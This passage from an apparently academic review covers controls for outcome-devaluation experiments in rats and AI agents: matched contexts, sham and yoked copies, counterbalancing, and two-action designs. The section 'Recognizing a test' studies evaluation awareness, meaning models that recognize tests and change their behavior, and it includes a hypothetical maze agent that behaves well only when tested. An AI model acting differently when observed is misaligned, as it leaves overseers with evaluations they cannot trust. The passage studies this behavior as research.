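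In that case, the control shows that the models' values match how the world usually works, but not that a model works out the value of hard work from its results. A model could have learned from human writing that people admire hard work and like promotions, and kept these as two separate preferences. Its values would then fit the realistic probabilities but not the unrealistic ones, even though it valued hard work for its own sake.

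If the models were given the unrealistic probabilities, the result is evidence against their reasoning flexibly about means. A model that valued hard work only for the promotion should value it less when told that it makes promotion less likely, and its new values should fit the new probabilities. A large mismatch would mean that the model had not adjusted. It might have kept a fixed preference for hard work or treated the statement as false, but only a failure to handle such an odd prompt would resemble generalization decrement.

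Other tests in the same study suggest that odd wording alone does not easily disturb these preferences. The rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed similar when the team translated the questions into other languages, introduced typing errors, changed the labels of the options or placed the questions after long passages about software. But these variations did not change the meaning of the options, so they do not show how a model handles a claim that contradicts what it has learned about the world, such as that hard work prevents promotion.

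A more direct test would use invented situations that no training text describes, with their probabilities given in the prompt and then reversed. A model would have no fixed liking for either starting situation, and both versions would be equally plausible. If the model's preference between the starting situations reversed along with the probabilities, it would be valuing those situations as means.

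The study also found that preferences carried over to some open-ended questions. For example, when asked which painting they would save from a fire, the most capable models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman describe a similar division in work by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A model's ranking of outcomes may therefore affect what it chooses or recommends without affecting how well it works. A maze agent chooses whether to go to a key, so the lack of an effect on writing does not imply that the agent would ignore the key's usefulness.

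### Recognizing a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. According to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), these tests indicate that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. A related difficulty is evaluation awareness, which AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes as recognizing an evaluation and changing behavior as a result.

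Evaluation awareness and generalization decrement can both lower a response, but they have different causes. Decrement occurs because the input differs from what the model learned from, whereas evaluation awareness requires the input to resemble something the model knows or give it grounds for inferring a test. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists three routes to awareness: noticing artificial details such as mock websites, remembering a published benchmark, and reasoning about why someone would write such a prompt. A well-known benchmark may be easy for a model to recognize because it is entirely familiar.

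The two causes also call for different remedies. Making a test more like the model's training material should reduce a decrement, but it could make recognition more likely if that material includes many published tests. A decrement also usually makes a response weaker or less organized, whereas a model that recognizes a test can respond differently without any loss of skill.

A maze containing a key but no door could lead a model to infer that it is being tested for distraction. The model might then ignore the key, yet still collect useless keys in a setting that seemed real. The low rate of collecting would be accurate for the test but a poor guide to the model's behavior elsewhere. A comparison maze with a working door might not reveal the problem, because nothing about that maze suggests a test.

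It is difficult to measure whether a model recognizes a test, because tests also tend to have a distinctive format. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple probes of internal activity could tell evaluation prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) shows that such a result can mislead, because a standard probe mostly detected format. When the researchers rewrote ordinary requests in the style of a benchmark, for instance as multiple-choice questions, this probe labeled 94.5% of them as evaluations. A probe trained on examples in which format and purpose varied independently mislabeled 7.2% of the same requests.

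Behavioral comparisons can run into the same difficulty. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B, the model from the maze experiments, evaluation-style prompts that asked it to show its work and everyday-style prompts that asked for the answer alone. Longer responses to the evaluation prompts could mean that the model recognized a test, or only that it followed the instructions.

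In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the prompts openly described a competition or a blind evaluation, regardless of the outcome offered. The models' recognition of a contest or evaluation therefore can't explain a difference between high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes. But it could have hidden one if the models wrote as they would in any contest and disregarded the prize.

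## Controls that hold the test context constant

An experimenter can devalue an outcome for a network by changing its weights through further training, by adding a cue or a sentence to its input, or by altering its internal activity. Each method changes something besides value, so the matched-context control has to undergo that other change too.

### How much of the drop belongs to the context

Suppose the key agent picks up visible keys at a rate of 0.90 in its training mazes. The experimenter then alters the maze and makes the door worthless, and the rate falls to 0.55. A copy of the agent, placed in the same altered maze where the door still gives reward, picks up keys at a rate of 0.60. Devaluation therefore accounts for only 0.05 of the 0.35 drop, and the altered maze accounts for the rest.

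| Maze | Door pays | Door is worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Training maze | 0.90 | not measured |
| Altered maze | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The altered maze alone accounts for 0.30 of the drop (0.90 − 0.60), and the loss of value accounts for the other 0.05 (0.60 − 0.55).

This control is possible only if the altered maze can look the same whether the door is valuable or worthless. Arghal and colleagues could not use it when they removed the door from the language model's maze, because a key has no use in a maze without a door. To use the control, an experimenter has to leave the door in view and convey in some other way that it is worthless.

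An effect of 0.05 is also hard to measure. With one choice per run and 100 runs per condition, the standard error of the difference is 0.07, which is larger than the effect. Detecting the effect with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level requires about 1,500 runs per condition.

### Crossing context with value

Subtracting 0.30 for the context assumes that the context does not alter value sensitivity, so that devaluation would also have caused a drop of 0.05 in the training maze. A fully crossed design checks this assumption by testing both values of the door in both mazes, which fills the empty cell in the table.

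If the missing rate is 0.85, devaluation lowers the rate by 0.05 in both mazes and the assumption holds. If it is 0.50, devaluation lowers the rate by 0.40 in the familiar maze but only 0.05 in the altered one. The agent then collects keys largely because of the door's value, which the test in the altered maze fails to show. If the missing rate is 0.90, the agent ignores the door's value in the familiar maze and is slightly sensitive to it only in the altered one, as some rats with a habit were in a new chamber.

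As with Thrailkill and Bouton's rats, the rate that counts as "no interaction" depends on the scale. It is 0.85 if the rates in both mazes fall by the same amount, 0.825 if they fall by the same proportion, and 0.88 if their log-odds change equally. A measured rate of 0.50 would be an interaction on all three scales, but a rate of 0.88 would be an interaction only on the first two, so the experimenter should choose the scale before seeing the results.

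Kendig and colleagues crossed value with context in their experiment on junk food. They tested every rat in all three chambers, varying the order between rats and retraining them for a day between tests. They also varied which smell and wall pattern accompanied the junk food, so a dislike of peppermint, for example, could not explain the result. The devaluation effect was significant when averaged over the three chambers (p = 0.028). Only the comparison between chambers showed that it was absent in the junk-food chamber.

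A network with fixed weights retains nothing between runs, so filling the empty cell requires either changing its weights or using a cue it learned in training.

### Sham and unpaired groups

A sham group goes through the devaluation procedure without the component that devalues the outcome. In *Stimulus control of habits*, some rats received lithium chloride and others received harmless saline. The two groups pressed equally in the extinction test. When presses brought food again, the saline rats pressed more, which confirmed that the food had lost value for the lithium chloride rats.

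Rats injected with saline get the same handling and injection as rats in the devaluation group, but they don't become ill. In the unpaired groups that Bouton describes, the rats become ill, but on a different day from when they receive the food. Adams and Dickinson's control also matches the illness, by giving rats an aversion to a food they never worked for. *Functional heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex dissociates outcome devaluation* combines that control with a crossed design, in which half the rats in each devaluation group had brain damage and half had sham surgery.

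An unpaired treatment must be timed carefully. Mangieri, Cofresí and Gonzales (2012), in *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior*, trained rats to press a lever for sugar water, with or without alcohol. Paired rats received lithium chloride straight after drinking, and unpaired rats received it 24 hours later. Every rat was tested in extinction 24 hours after the injection. This gave both groups the same time to recover, but it meant the unpaired rats had gone a day longer without the drink. Mangieri and colleagues also ran pilot experiments to find a treatment that devalued the drink only when drink and injection were paired. If the unpaired injection had also devalued the drink, comparing the two groups would have hidden the effect of devaluation.

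An unpaired group for the key agent could be set up with two copies of the agent. In the separate room, the first copy still earns 1 point for opening the door but is immediately penalized 2 points. The second copy, the unpaired control, opens the door just as often and receives just as many penalties, but the penalties come on visits when the room contains no door. Both copies receive the same points and penalties and spend the same time in the room, but only the first has reason to learn that opening the door loses a point overall.

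A sham copy whose door gives the usual reward is easier to set up but matches the devalued copy less closely. Only the devalued copy has been through a period of poor rewards, and it might have learned to do less of everything.

### Identical copies with different value histories

Experimenters rely on large groups of rats to even out individual differences, but networks can start out identical. Schulz and Scheuber recommend an identical, untreated copy as the baseline for any claim that an experience changed a machine. They add that comparison with an untreated copy shows only that the machine's history as a whole had an effect. Attributing the effect to one feature requires a control with the same history minus that feature.

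A copy of the key agent that never visited the separate room is a poor control, because any difference between the two agents could come from the extra training, the small room or the long absence from the mazes. A better control is a copy that visits the same room for the same number of steps but finds a door that gives a reward.

Even then, the copies' histories can diverge, because a copy that finds the door worthless will stop opening it while the other keeps opening it. Schulz (2026) solved this problem in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*. The study tested whether a language model learns a new task faster after training in which its rewards depended on its own answers, so it is not a devaluation test.

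In the first experiment, two copies of a small model played a game of two turns, answering A or B at each. One copy usually earned a reward for answering B and then A. The other, which animal researchers would call "yoked", received the same rewards in the same order whatever it answered. Across eight such pairs, the copies that earned their rewards answered B and then A in 4,039 of 4,096 episodes, and the yoked copies did so in 634.

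The copies with control later learned faster, but they had also practiced different answers. Schulz trained more copies to reproduce those answers without the rewards. On the new task, the copies with control gained 3.81 percentage points more than reference copies that had no reward learning. The copies that only reproduced the answers gained 3.35 points more than the reference copies, so most of the benefit could have come from practice.

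In the second experiment, both copies trained on the same predetermined answers in the same order, with two rewards in every batch of eight episodes. For one copy, the rewards always followed B and then A, while for the other they fell on episodes chosen without regard to the answers. The first copy learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs, by 8.67 points on average.

The same method would work for the maze. The experimenter would record one set of visits to the door, train both copies on that recording and change only the reward attached to each opening. Schulz also cleared the prompt and reset the training algorithm's running averages before the test, so that only the weights retained any effect of the training history. A maze agent's memory needs clearing for the same reason. Because reward history affected how fast the models learned, neither copy should keep learning during the devaluation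 test. Otherwise, one might adapt to the test sooner than the other, and the difference in key collecting would partly reflect learning speed.

Changing the weights also brings two risks that identical starting points do not remove:

- **General damage.** The new training may have harmed the network as a whole. Schulz and Scheuber would test unrelated abilities, or the learning of an unrelated task, in both copies. In the maze, both copies might have to reach a flag that pays a reward of its own.
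- **Training mechanics.** Practice, forgetting or a reduced ability to learn may produce the change. The remedy is a control that takes the same number of training steps on neutral material, or with rewards unrelated to the claimed change.

Schulz and Scheuber also audited 43 studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or induce comparable states. Most had compared the machine with an identical copy, and only seven had no comparison at all. But in 13 studies the data favored another explanation, and in 12 of those a description, an instruction or a change in the content of the input was enough to reproduce at least part of the effect. An identical network is thus a weak control if it receives a different input. (Two language models rated the studies, and no human coder checked the ratings.)

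Running one pair of copies many times shows how that pair behaves, but another agent trained from scratch might behave differently. Schulz therefore treated each pair as a single observation or, when there were several starting models, each starting model.

### A cue for value that the agent already knows

One network can serve as its own control if it is trained with a suitable cue. Suppose every training maze contains a lamp that is blue when the door gives a reward and yellow when it doesn't. Both colors are familiar at test, so the color's novelty can't explain the agent's response to yellow.

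Yellow might still make keys harder to see. The experimenter can check this by training a second set of networks with the colors reversed. Suppose the collection rate is 0.30 lower under yellow than under blue when yellow means "worthless", and 0.10 lower under blue than under yellow when blue means "worthless". If the effects of value and color add, the value effect is the average, 0.20. Yellow itself lowers the rate by 0.10, which increases the difference in the first set and reduces it in the second. Schulz took a similar precaution by repeating every test with the two answer symbols swapped.

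Counterbalancing does not show what the network learned about the lamp. If keys often appeared under a yellow lamp in training, the network has direct experience that picking them up then brings nothing. It may have learned the rule "leave keys when the lamp is yellow", which it could follow perfectly without representing the door or its reward. This is also not outcome devaluation in the strict sense, because the door did not lose its value after the agent had learned to collect keys.

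A stricter version would keep the lamp out of the training mazes. The agent learns to collect keys in mazes without a lamp, and separately learns what the lamp's colors mean in a room with a door but no keys. In the test, a lamp appears in the maze for the first time, in one color or the other. To ignore keys under yellow, the agent has to connect the keys with the door and the door with the lamp. The lamp makes the maze less familiar, but equally so for both colors. But a lamp of either color might disrupt the agent's behavior so much that it collects few keys.

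The agent might also have learned that any action is worth little in a yellow room. Counterbalancing the colors cannot rule this out, because the agent would be acting less because of what the lamp signals, not because of its color. The test needs a second action with its own outcome to rule this out.

### One failed call, several messages

For a language-model agent, the cue is usually a sentence. Zhou and Ackerman kept their writing prompts fixed and changed only the promised outcome. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, built a more elaborate set of matched messages to study whether small agents repeat a mistake after reading that it failed. The same controls apply to devaluation tests, although this study was not one, since no outcome lost value.

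Some agents act by writing short commands, or calls, to software tools. Gumaan chose a faulty call, for example one with a missing argument, and measured how likely the model was to write it. He then added the call and its error message to the transcript and measured again. The faulty call became more likely in all six models, which had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters.

The record of a failed call contains both the error message and the text of the call, so a rise in the call's probability doesn't by itself show that the model misread the message. To separate the two effects, Gumaan followed the same call with an error message, a success message or a neutral acknowledgement. In the smallest model, the full failure record raised the log-probability of the call by 23.92 nats (each nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7), and the call with a neutral acknowledgement raised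 it by 21.69. The error message therefore added only 2.23 nats, and the rest came from having the call in the transcript. This is the same subtraction as in the maze, where the control was an altered maze whose door still gives a reward.

Gumaan's neutral message, "Call recorded", might sound mildly positive, so he repeated the analysis with the success message as the reference. The text of the call still accounted for most of the rise. Error messages are also longer than the neutral message, so he padded the neutral message to the same length. The contribution of the failure news then fell from 2.84 nats to 2.43 in the models he compared, so length had accounted for a little of it.

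To test whether any recorded failure would make any plausible call more likely, a placebo transcript showed a different faulty call failing with its own error message. The call of interest was 13.71 nats less likely after the placebo than after its own failure, so most of the rise depended on that particular call. But both calls were faulty versions of the same correct one and shared most of their text, so the model could still copy much of the call of interest from the placebo. As Gumaan points out, 13.71 nats is therefore a minimum for the part of the rise specific to that call.

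A devaluation message is also hard to match with a control. "The keys are now worthless" contains the word "keys", which might by itself draw a small model toward them. An experimenter could compare it with two imperfect controls. "The keys are still useful" keeps the topic but reverses the meaning, while "The coins are now worthless" keeps the claim of worthlessness but applies it to a different object.

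### Changing the network under the same input

An experimenter can also intervene inside the network without changing its input, which is the central step in the devaluation experiment that Schulz and Scheuber propose. If a language-model agent keeps responding for a worthless outcome, it may have a weak record of which response earns which outcome, or an overly strong pathway linking a cue directly to a response. The table gives the results expected under each explanation.

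| Explanation | Effect of training length | Knowledge of which response earns what | Silencing the direct pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Responding persists after short and long training | Impaired | Does not restore sensitivity |
| Excess habit | Responding persists only after long training | Intact | Restores sensitivity |

Schulz and Scheuber give the most weight to silencing. A language model has been trained on texts about habits, so it may produce the pattern in the second column because those texts describe it. Silencing leaves the prompt unchanged, so neither the prompt nor its unfamiliarity can explain a change in the response. However, the experiment needs a network with distinct goal-directed and habitual parts, and Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that current networks rarely have them.

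Silencing can also push the network's internal activity outside its usual range, with effects much like those of an unfamiliar input. The control for this is an equally large intervention that should be unrelated to value. Berg and Kaiser (2026) used this control in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They had seven language models write short passages about two meaningless "zones" and then process the finished text again. While each model processed the passages about one zone, they added a pattern derived from descriptions of pleasant or unpleasant states to its internal activity. They switched the pattern off before asking the model which zone it would continue in.

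Berg and Kaiser kept the visible text the same in every condition, and in five of the seven models a more positive pattern still made the treated zone more attractive. Random patterns of equal strength, added as a sham control, had much smaller effects. Keeping the text fixed mattered because when the models wrote with the pattern applied, it changed their words, and those words alone shifted the later choice.

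Reversing the pattern's sign also controls for disturbance. If disturbance makes a zone less attractive by D whichever sign is used, and value shifts the choice by V, then a positive pattern changes the choice by V − D and an equally strong negative one changes it by −V − D. Half the difference between these changes is V. Disturbance was a concern here because some patterns unrelated to pleasantness moved the choice in the same direction whichever sign they had.

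The experiment shows that an experimenter can change how attractive an option is to a model without changing anything the model reads. It is not a devaluation test, because the models had not learned to work for either zone.

*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) instead removes a pattern of this kind while Qwen3-4B chooses moves in a maze. It measures the distance between the model's announced moves in good-outcome and bad-outcome conditions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Before reward training in the maze, removal barely changed the distance (0.2345, against 0.2387 for a sham removal). After one run of that training, removal reduced the distance from 0.1125 to 0.0908, while removing random patterns had almost no effect. The pattern therefore contributed to the difference between the conditions, but about four-fifths of that difference remained after its removal.

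### Differences that matching can miss

A network may respond to a detail that the experimenter never considered. In a separate experiment where the agents chose their own calls, Gumaan added the same formatting example to every prompt. The example contained a short dialogue with speaker labels, and the models began copying the label "you:" into their calls, which caused the software to reject those calls. This happened more often in some conditions than in others, so the example distorted the comparison even though it was identical in every prompt. Gumaan discarded the run and removed the labels.

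One check is to train a classifier to distinguish the two conditions using everything the agent receives except the value cue. If it succeeds, the conditions differ in some other way. If it fails, the agent may still detect a difference that the classifier missed.

The two copies' inputs also stop matching once the copies behave differently. A copy that skips the first key sees an emptier inventory and a different part of the maze from then on, so later differences in key collecting may be consequences of that first choice. The experimenter can avoid this by comparing only the first choice, or by showing both copies the same recorded screens and measuring the probability of each action. Gumaan's main measurements used fixed transcripts in this way.

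Even with matched inputs, the devaluation may have failed in some agents. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found that people who misunderstood the devaluation instructions were more likely to look habitual. They also recommend checking each participant, because a minority can cause a fall in the outcome's average pleasantness rating. For artificial agents, that means checking every copy, or every run if the devaluation is in the prompt. The check should follow the test, because asking about the door's value changes the context.

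An exact match of inputs also does not establish why a devalued agent stops. A language model that reads "the keys are worthless" may treat the sentence as an instruction to leave them. This is less likely if the prompt states only that the door no longer gives a reward, because the model then has to infer what that means for the keys. But if its training included many worthless doors with keys nearby, it could still be following a learned rule, as with the yellow lamp.

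## Comparisons with actions whose outcomes kept their value

After devaluation, an agent may leave keys alone only because it has become reluctant to act in general. The experimenter can check this with a second action whose outcome has kept its value.

### Two actions and two outcomes

Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla used such a pair of actions in 1985, with food pellets and sugar water as the outcomes. In this design, a rat learns to press a lever for one food and to pull a chain for the other. The experimenter pairs one food with illness and leaves the other alone, then tests both actions in the same chamber without food. Other rats go through the same procedure with the foods swapped. (Kendig and colleagues' experiment with junk food had the same structure, with two levers.)

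Adams and Dickinson compared different groups of rats, whereas this design compares two actions by the same rat. If the illness, the handling or the missing food makes a rat less active in general, it should perform both actions less often. The table shows the expected results.

| Cause at work | Action for the devalued outcome | Action for the other outcome |
|---|---|---|
| General decrement only | Falls | Falls about as much |
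| Value sensitivity only | Falls | Changes little |
| Both | Falls most | Falls somewhat |
| Neither | Stays the same | Stays the same |

### Sour water and bitter water

Rescorla (1990), in *Instrumental responses become associated with reinforcers that differ in one feature*, ran this test with two almost identical outcomes. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain for plain water. For four more days, one action earned water with a trace of bitter quinine, and the other earned water with a trace of sour hydrochloric acid. The rats worked about as fast for either flavor as they had for plain water, at 9 to 10 responses a minute.

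Rescorla then removed the lever and the chain for six days. On alternate days, the rats drank one flavor and were injected with lithium chloride, or drank the other and were not injected. By the third injection, every rat refused the poisoned flavor after a first lick but drank all of the other. The next day, Rescorla returned the lever and chain for ten minutes, and neither produced any water.

The rats made 66% of their responses on the action whose flavor had kept its value. The difference in response rates was not significant (p between 0.05 and 0.10), largely because individual rats had favored the lever or the chain from the start. Rescorla therefore measured how far each rat's preference had shifted. The action for the poisoned flavor fell from 50% of responses in the last training session to 34% in the test, a significant change (p < 0.01).

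The effect was smaller than in the 1985 experiment, and the rats responded less overall. Rescorla suggests that the aversion may have spread from one flavor to the other because both outcomes were mostly water. If so, devaluation itself reduced the rate of the comparison action, and an experimenter who attributed the whole reduction to general decrement would underestimate value sensitivity. The two outcomes should therefore be easy to tell apart.

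### The same test for a network

Suppose each training maze contains tickets and a ticket gate as well as the keys and the locked door. Tickets work like keys, so passing the gate uses up one ticket and gives one point. Training continues until the agent picks up keys and tickets equally often when they are within reach.

The experimenter then moves the agent to a separate room with no keys or tickets to collect. On some visits the agent starts with a key, and the door gives no reward. On others it starts with a ticket, and the gate still gives one point. Finally, the experimenter fixes the agent's weights, returns it to the maze and counts the keys and tickets it picks up, ending each run before the agent reaches the door or the gate. A second copy of the trained agent goes through the same steps, except that the gate gives no reward and the door still gives one point.

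If the agent picked up both items at a rate of 0.80 before, it might now pick up keys at 0.30 and tickets at 0.70. The 0.10 fall for tickets estimates how much the extra training and altered test reduced collecting in general. The remaining 0.40 of the fall for keys is evidence of value sensitivity. If both rates had fallen to 0.45, the fall for keys would not have been evidence of value sensitivity.

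*Response-outcome associations remain functional through interference treatments* (Rescorla, 1996) reports a general change of this kind. Besides the lever and the chain, the rats had two other actions, only one of which was rewarded, with a sweet drink that kept its value throughout. The rats made 89% of their responses on the rewarded action at the end of training, but only 77% in a test without rewards after the ten days it took to devalue another food. The break, the lack of rewards or both may have made the rats distinguish less well between the two actions.

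The agent must also have learned both actions well. Iguchi, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found that after two sessions of training on one lever, rats did not reliably prefer it to a lever that had never produced food. At that stage, their pressing was also insensitive to devaluation. An agent that had barely learned the maze might likewise treat keys and tickets as interchangeable, so devaluing the door would reduce responding for both or neither. A simple check is to place the agent in a maze with a gate but no door and see whether it prefers tickets.

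Simulated learners have faced tasks of this form. In *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards*, pressing a lever then entering a food tray earns one reward, while pulling a chain then entering the tray earns a different reward of equal value. Han and colleagues' T-maze also had two outcomes, but one was worth twice as much as the other. The robots learned to pursue the better exit, so turning right was not a well-established action that a general decrement could have weakened.

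### Helping at a growing cost

A comparison action can also guard against the opposite mistake. An agent that keeps working for a devalued outcome may seem specifically attached to that outcome when it is inflexible in everything it does.

Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) make this argument about moral behavior in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*. Their example is a person who volunteers at a charity to impress a date and stops when the date leaves. A volunteer who stays seems to have better motives, but might be someone who never responds to rising costs. Mao and colleagues therefore judge that one agent acts more morally than another only if the first is less sensitive to cost when the behavior is morally relevant and still adjusts to cost when the behavior is morally neutral.

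The test of the first condition used pairs of reinforcement learning agents that gathered fruit. The tall agent could reach all the fruit and digest every kind. The short agent could reach only shrubs and digest only yellow fruit, so it needed the tall agent to pick yellow fruit from the trees and drop it. A desert separated the yellow fruit from the red, and crossing it took time that the tall agent could have spent eating.

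The team trained three tall agents whose reward included a penalty for getting too far ahead of the short agent. The penalty had a weight of 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. The agents trained in deserts up to 15 squares wide and were tested in deserts up to 20 squares wide. As the desert widened, the agent with the largest penalty consistently helped more than the agent with the middle penalty, and the agent with the smallest penalty stopped helping.

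Mao and colleagues draw no conclusion about the agents' moral cognition, because they did not test a morally neutral behavior. The most helpful agent may have been insensitive to costs of every kind.

The neutral behavior in Mao and colleagues' test, like the non-devalued action in a devaluation test, helps show whether a result is specific to one behavior. But Mao and colleagues make an action more costly without changing its outcome. Their neutral behavior should also become more costly, so a flexible agent should do less of it. In a devaluation test, the non-devalued action keeps both its cost and its outcome, so a flexible agent should continue with it.

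The neutral behavior would not remove every effect of context either. A wider desert changes what the agent sees as well as how much reward it loses by helping, and the agent was not trained on widths above 15, so some of the decline there could be generalization decrement. Helping also begins with the short agent trying and failing to pick a yellow fruit, so it might decline because the short agent tries less often. A useful comparison would be to put extra fruit for the tall agent across the same desert and see whether it still crosses. Training more agents for each penalty would also help, because with only one, some of the differences may come from chance variation in training.

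### When only one outcome looks different

The main weakness of the two-action design is that it assumes a change of context affects both actions equally. Suppose an agent collects keys for a door and tickets for a gate, and the experimenter makes the door worthless, paints it gray, and leaves the gate unchanged. If the agent no longer recognizes the door, it may stop collecting keys but continue collecting tickets, as value sensitivity also predicts. Devaluing the gate instead in a second copy of the agent doesn't help, because the gray paint is then on the gate. That copy fails to recognize the gate and collects fewer tickets.

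The experimenter could paint both the door and the gate, or add a matched-context control in which the gray door still gives a point.

Devaluation can have a similar effect even when nothing in the chamber changes. Letting an animal eat its fill of a food (specific satiety) makes the food less attractive, but it may also dull the animal's internal representation of the food's taste and smell, much as a strong smell fades for someone who stays in the room. Panayi and Killcross (2022) tested this possibility in *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*.

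In one experiment, rats learned that three sounds signaled three foods, including a lemon drink and a peppermint drink. Separately, they learned to press one lever for the lemon drink and another for the peppermint. Normally, a sound that signals the lemon drink increases pressing on the lemon lever more than on the peppermint lever. Earlier studies had found that this selective effect persists after illness has made rats averse to the drink, so it seems to depend on which food the sound brings to mind and not on how much the rat values that food.

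In the second experiment, 14 rats were tested with one lever at a time. When the lever's drink had kept its value, the matching sound increased pressing more than the other drink's sound did (p = 0.034). After specific satiety, when the rats had just drunk their fill of the lever's drink, the two sounds had similar effects (p = 0.605). Panayi and Killcross conclude that an hour of drinking made it harder for the sound to bring the drink to mind.

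Two other 2022 reports, by Lingawi and colleagues and by Sommer and colleagues, found that the selective effect persisted after specific satiety. Panayi and Killcross point out that the rats in both studies already pressed the devalued lever less before the sounds began, which makes the effect of a sound harder to measure. The evidence for their own explanation is also indirect, because they used other experiments to rule out lost value and reduced hunger but did not manipulate the dulling itself. They suggest giving rats a brief taste of something new after the drink, which should restore the effect if they are right.

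A rat might press less after specific satiety partly because the lever no longer brings the food clearly to mind. Comparison with a lever for a different food would not reveal this, because satiety leaves that food unaffected. Retraining a network at a worthless door could likewise change how the network represents the door, as well as the value it assigns to the door. Before devaluation, an experimenter could train a probe to detect the door from the network's internal activity, then check after devaluation whether the probe still works.

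### When both actions fall by half

The comparison is also harder to interpret if the agent performed one action more often to begin with. In this example, the experimenter tests key collecting and ticket collecting separately, before and after making the door worthless.

| Action | Before | After | Raw drop | Proportional drop | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting keys (door worthless) | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 50% | 2.40 |
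| Collecting tickets (gate still pays) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% | 1.25 |

Both actions fell by half, so a decrement that halves every response would explain the result completely. This holds even though key collecting fell by 0.15 more than the other action in absolute terms, and by almost twice as much in log-odds, which looks like value sensitivity.

The right scale depends on how the decrement works, which the experimenter usually doesn't know. Halving is only one possibility. If both actions drift toward a constant guess of 0.20, with 60% of the weight on the guess, key collecting falls from 0.90 to 0.48 (a 47% drop) and ticket collecting from 0.60 to 0.36 (a 40% drop). An experimenter using the proportional scale would then still see some value sensitivity where there is none.

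Matching the baselines avoids most of this problem. If both actions start at 0.75 and the decrement affects them in the same way, they end at the same rate, whatever scale is used. If the devalued action ends lower, it has fallen further on every scale. The experimenter can match the rates by adjusting the number and distance of the keys and tickets. The two actions should also be equally common across training, or the decrement may shift their rates toward different values.

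Counterbalancing controls for remaining differences between the actions and between their outcomes. In Rescorla's 1996 experiment, half the rats pressed the lever for pellets and pulled the chain for sugar water, and the other half did the reverse. He also devalued pellets for half the rats and sugar water for the rest. The rats had worked somewhat faster for pellets, though not reliably. If he had always devalued the same food, such a difference could have looked like an effect of devaluation.

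In the example with keys and tickets, the experimenter would make the gate worthless for a second copy of the agent. If the altered test halves every response, that copy also collects keys at a rate of 0.45, although its door still gives a point. Comparing the two copies' rates of collecting keys then shows that devaluing the door made no difference. But if devaluation has an effect, its size still depends on the scale.

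Both actions can also be tested together. In the halving example, keys would make up 60% of all pickups before and after, if the agent kept the same proportions when both items were available. Joint tests can also be more sensitive. In Panayi and Killcross's experiments, satiety clearly reduced pressing for the devalued drink when both levers were present, but with one lever the reduction was significant only in the first three minutes. But in a joint test the actions compete for time, so an agent that collects fewer keys may collect more tickets, which could hide a general decrement.

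### Raising an outcome's value

The experimenter can also make one outcome more valuable and see whether the agent more often takes the action that produces it. Generalization decrement weakens responses, so it does not readily explain why one action would become more frequent while the other did not. However, an agent that already picks up tickets 95% of the time has little room to show an increase.

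In a second experiment in his 1990 study, Rescorla trained 16 more rats to earn sour water with one action and bitter water with the other. He then gave them both flavors freely, one sweetened with sugar, and tested the actions without any water. The rats performed both equally often at first. Responding declined over four days, but more slowly for the action that had earned the sweetened flavor, and the difference was significant by the last two days (p < 0.02).

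So the action that earned the improved flavor declined more slowly rather than increasing. Rescorla also had no independent check that sugar had made the flavor more attractive. He suggests that free drinks of a flavor might suppress the action that earns it, and that sugar might merely reduce this suppression.

In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, Watson, Gladwin and colleagues (2022) combined increases and decreases in value in one test. Participants pressed a key to collect ice creams from passing vans and scooters. Each vehicle always carried the same ice cream, and a screen showed which ice creams would earn a point and which would lose one. During training, the correct response to each vehicle was always the same, either pressing or not pressing. In the test, the ice creams changed value from block to block, so the trained response to each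 vehicle was correct half the time and the opposite response was correct the other half.

The 28 participants in the analysis were less accurate when the correct response had changed, whether they now had to press or hold back (p < 0.001). Watson and colleagues attribute these errors to habit. A general weakening of pressing can't explain both kinds of error, because it would have made participants miss more valuable ice creams but collect fewer worthless ones by mistake. However, Watson and colleagues had excluded eight people who pressed on fewer than a quarter of the trials in which an ice cream had gained value, and pressing may have weakened generally in some of them.

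An artificial agent may already have an input that changes what an outcome is worth. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied an agent trained on a survival game in which it has to eat and drink. They changed its health, its water level and whether water was nearby, and kept the rest of the screen the same. In 82% of the situations they tested, nearby water added most to the agent's predicted reward when it was in poor health and had no water left. The figure for food was 83%.

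These predictions come from the agent's critic, and the CoinRun agents showed that a critic's predictions can conflict with the agent's actions. To test behavior, an experimenter could empty the agent's water supply and check that it drinks more but does not eat more. Low water is familiar from training, so the change should cause little generalization decrement. But the agent may also have learned during training to drink whenever its water is low, without evaluating the outcome.

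Drift toward a constant guess can still raise the rate of one action without raising the other. Suppose that in one part of the maze the agent picks up tickets at a rate of 0.10 and keys at 0.50, and that each action made up 30% of its training. If an unfamiliar change puts 60% of the weight on the constant guess, the rate for tickets rises to 0.22 (0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.30) and the rate for keys falls to 0.38. An experimenter who had just raised the gate's reward might mistake this pattern for sensitivity to value.

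One safeguard is to choose a part of the maze where the agent performs both actions more often than it did across training, so that drift can only lower both rates. Another is to raise the door's reward in a second copy. Drift would increase ticket collecting in both copies, whereas a value-sensitive agent would collect more of whichever item leads to the better reward. An agent trained by reward may have a default that differs from its training frequencies, but the experimenter can estimate that default by showing the agent scrambled mazes.

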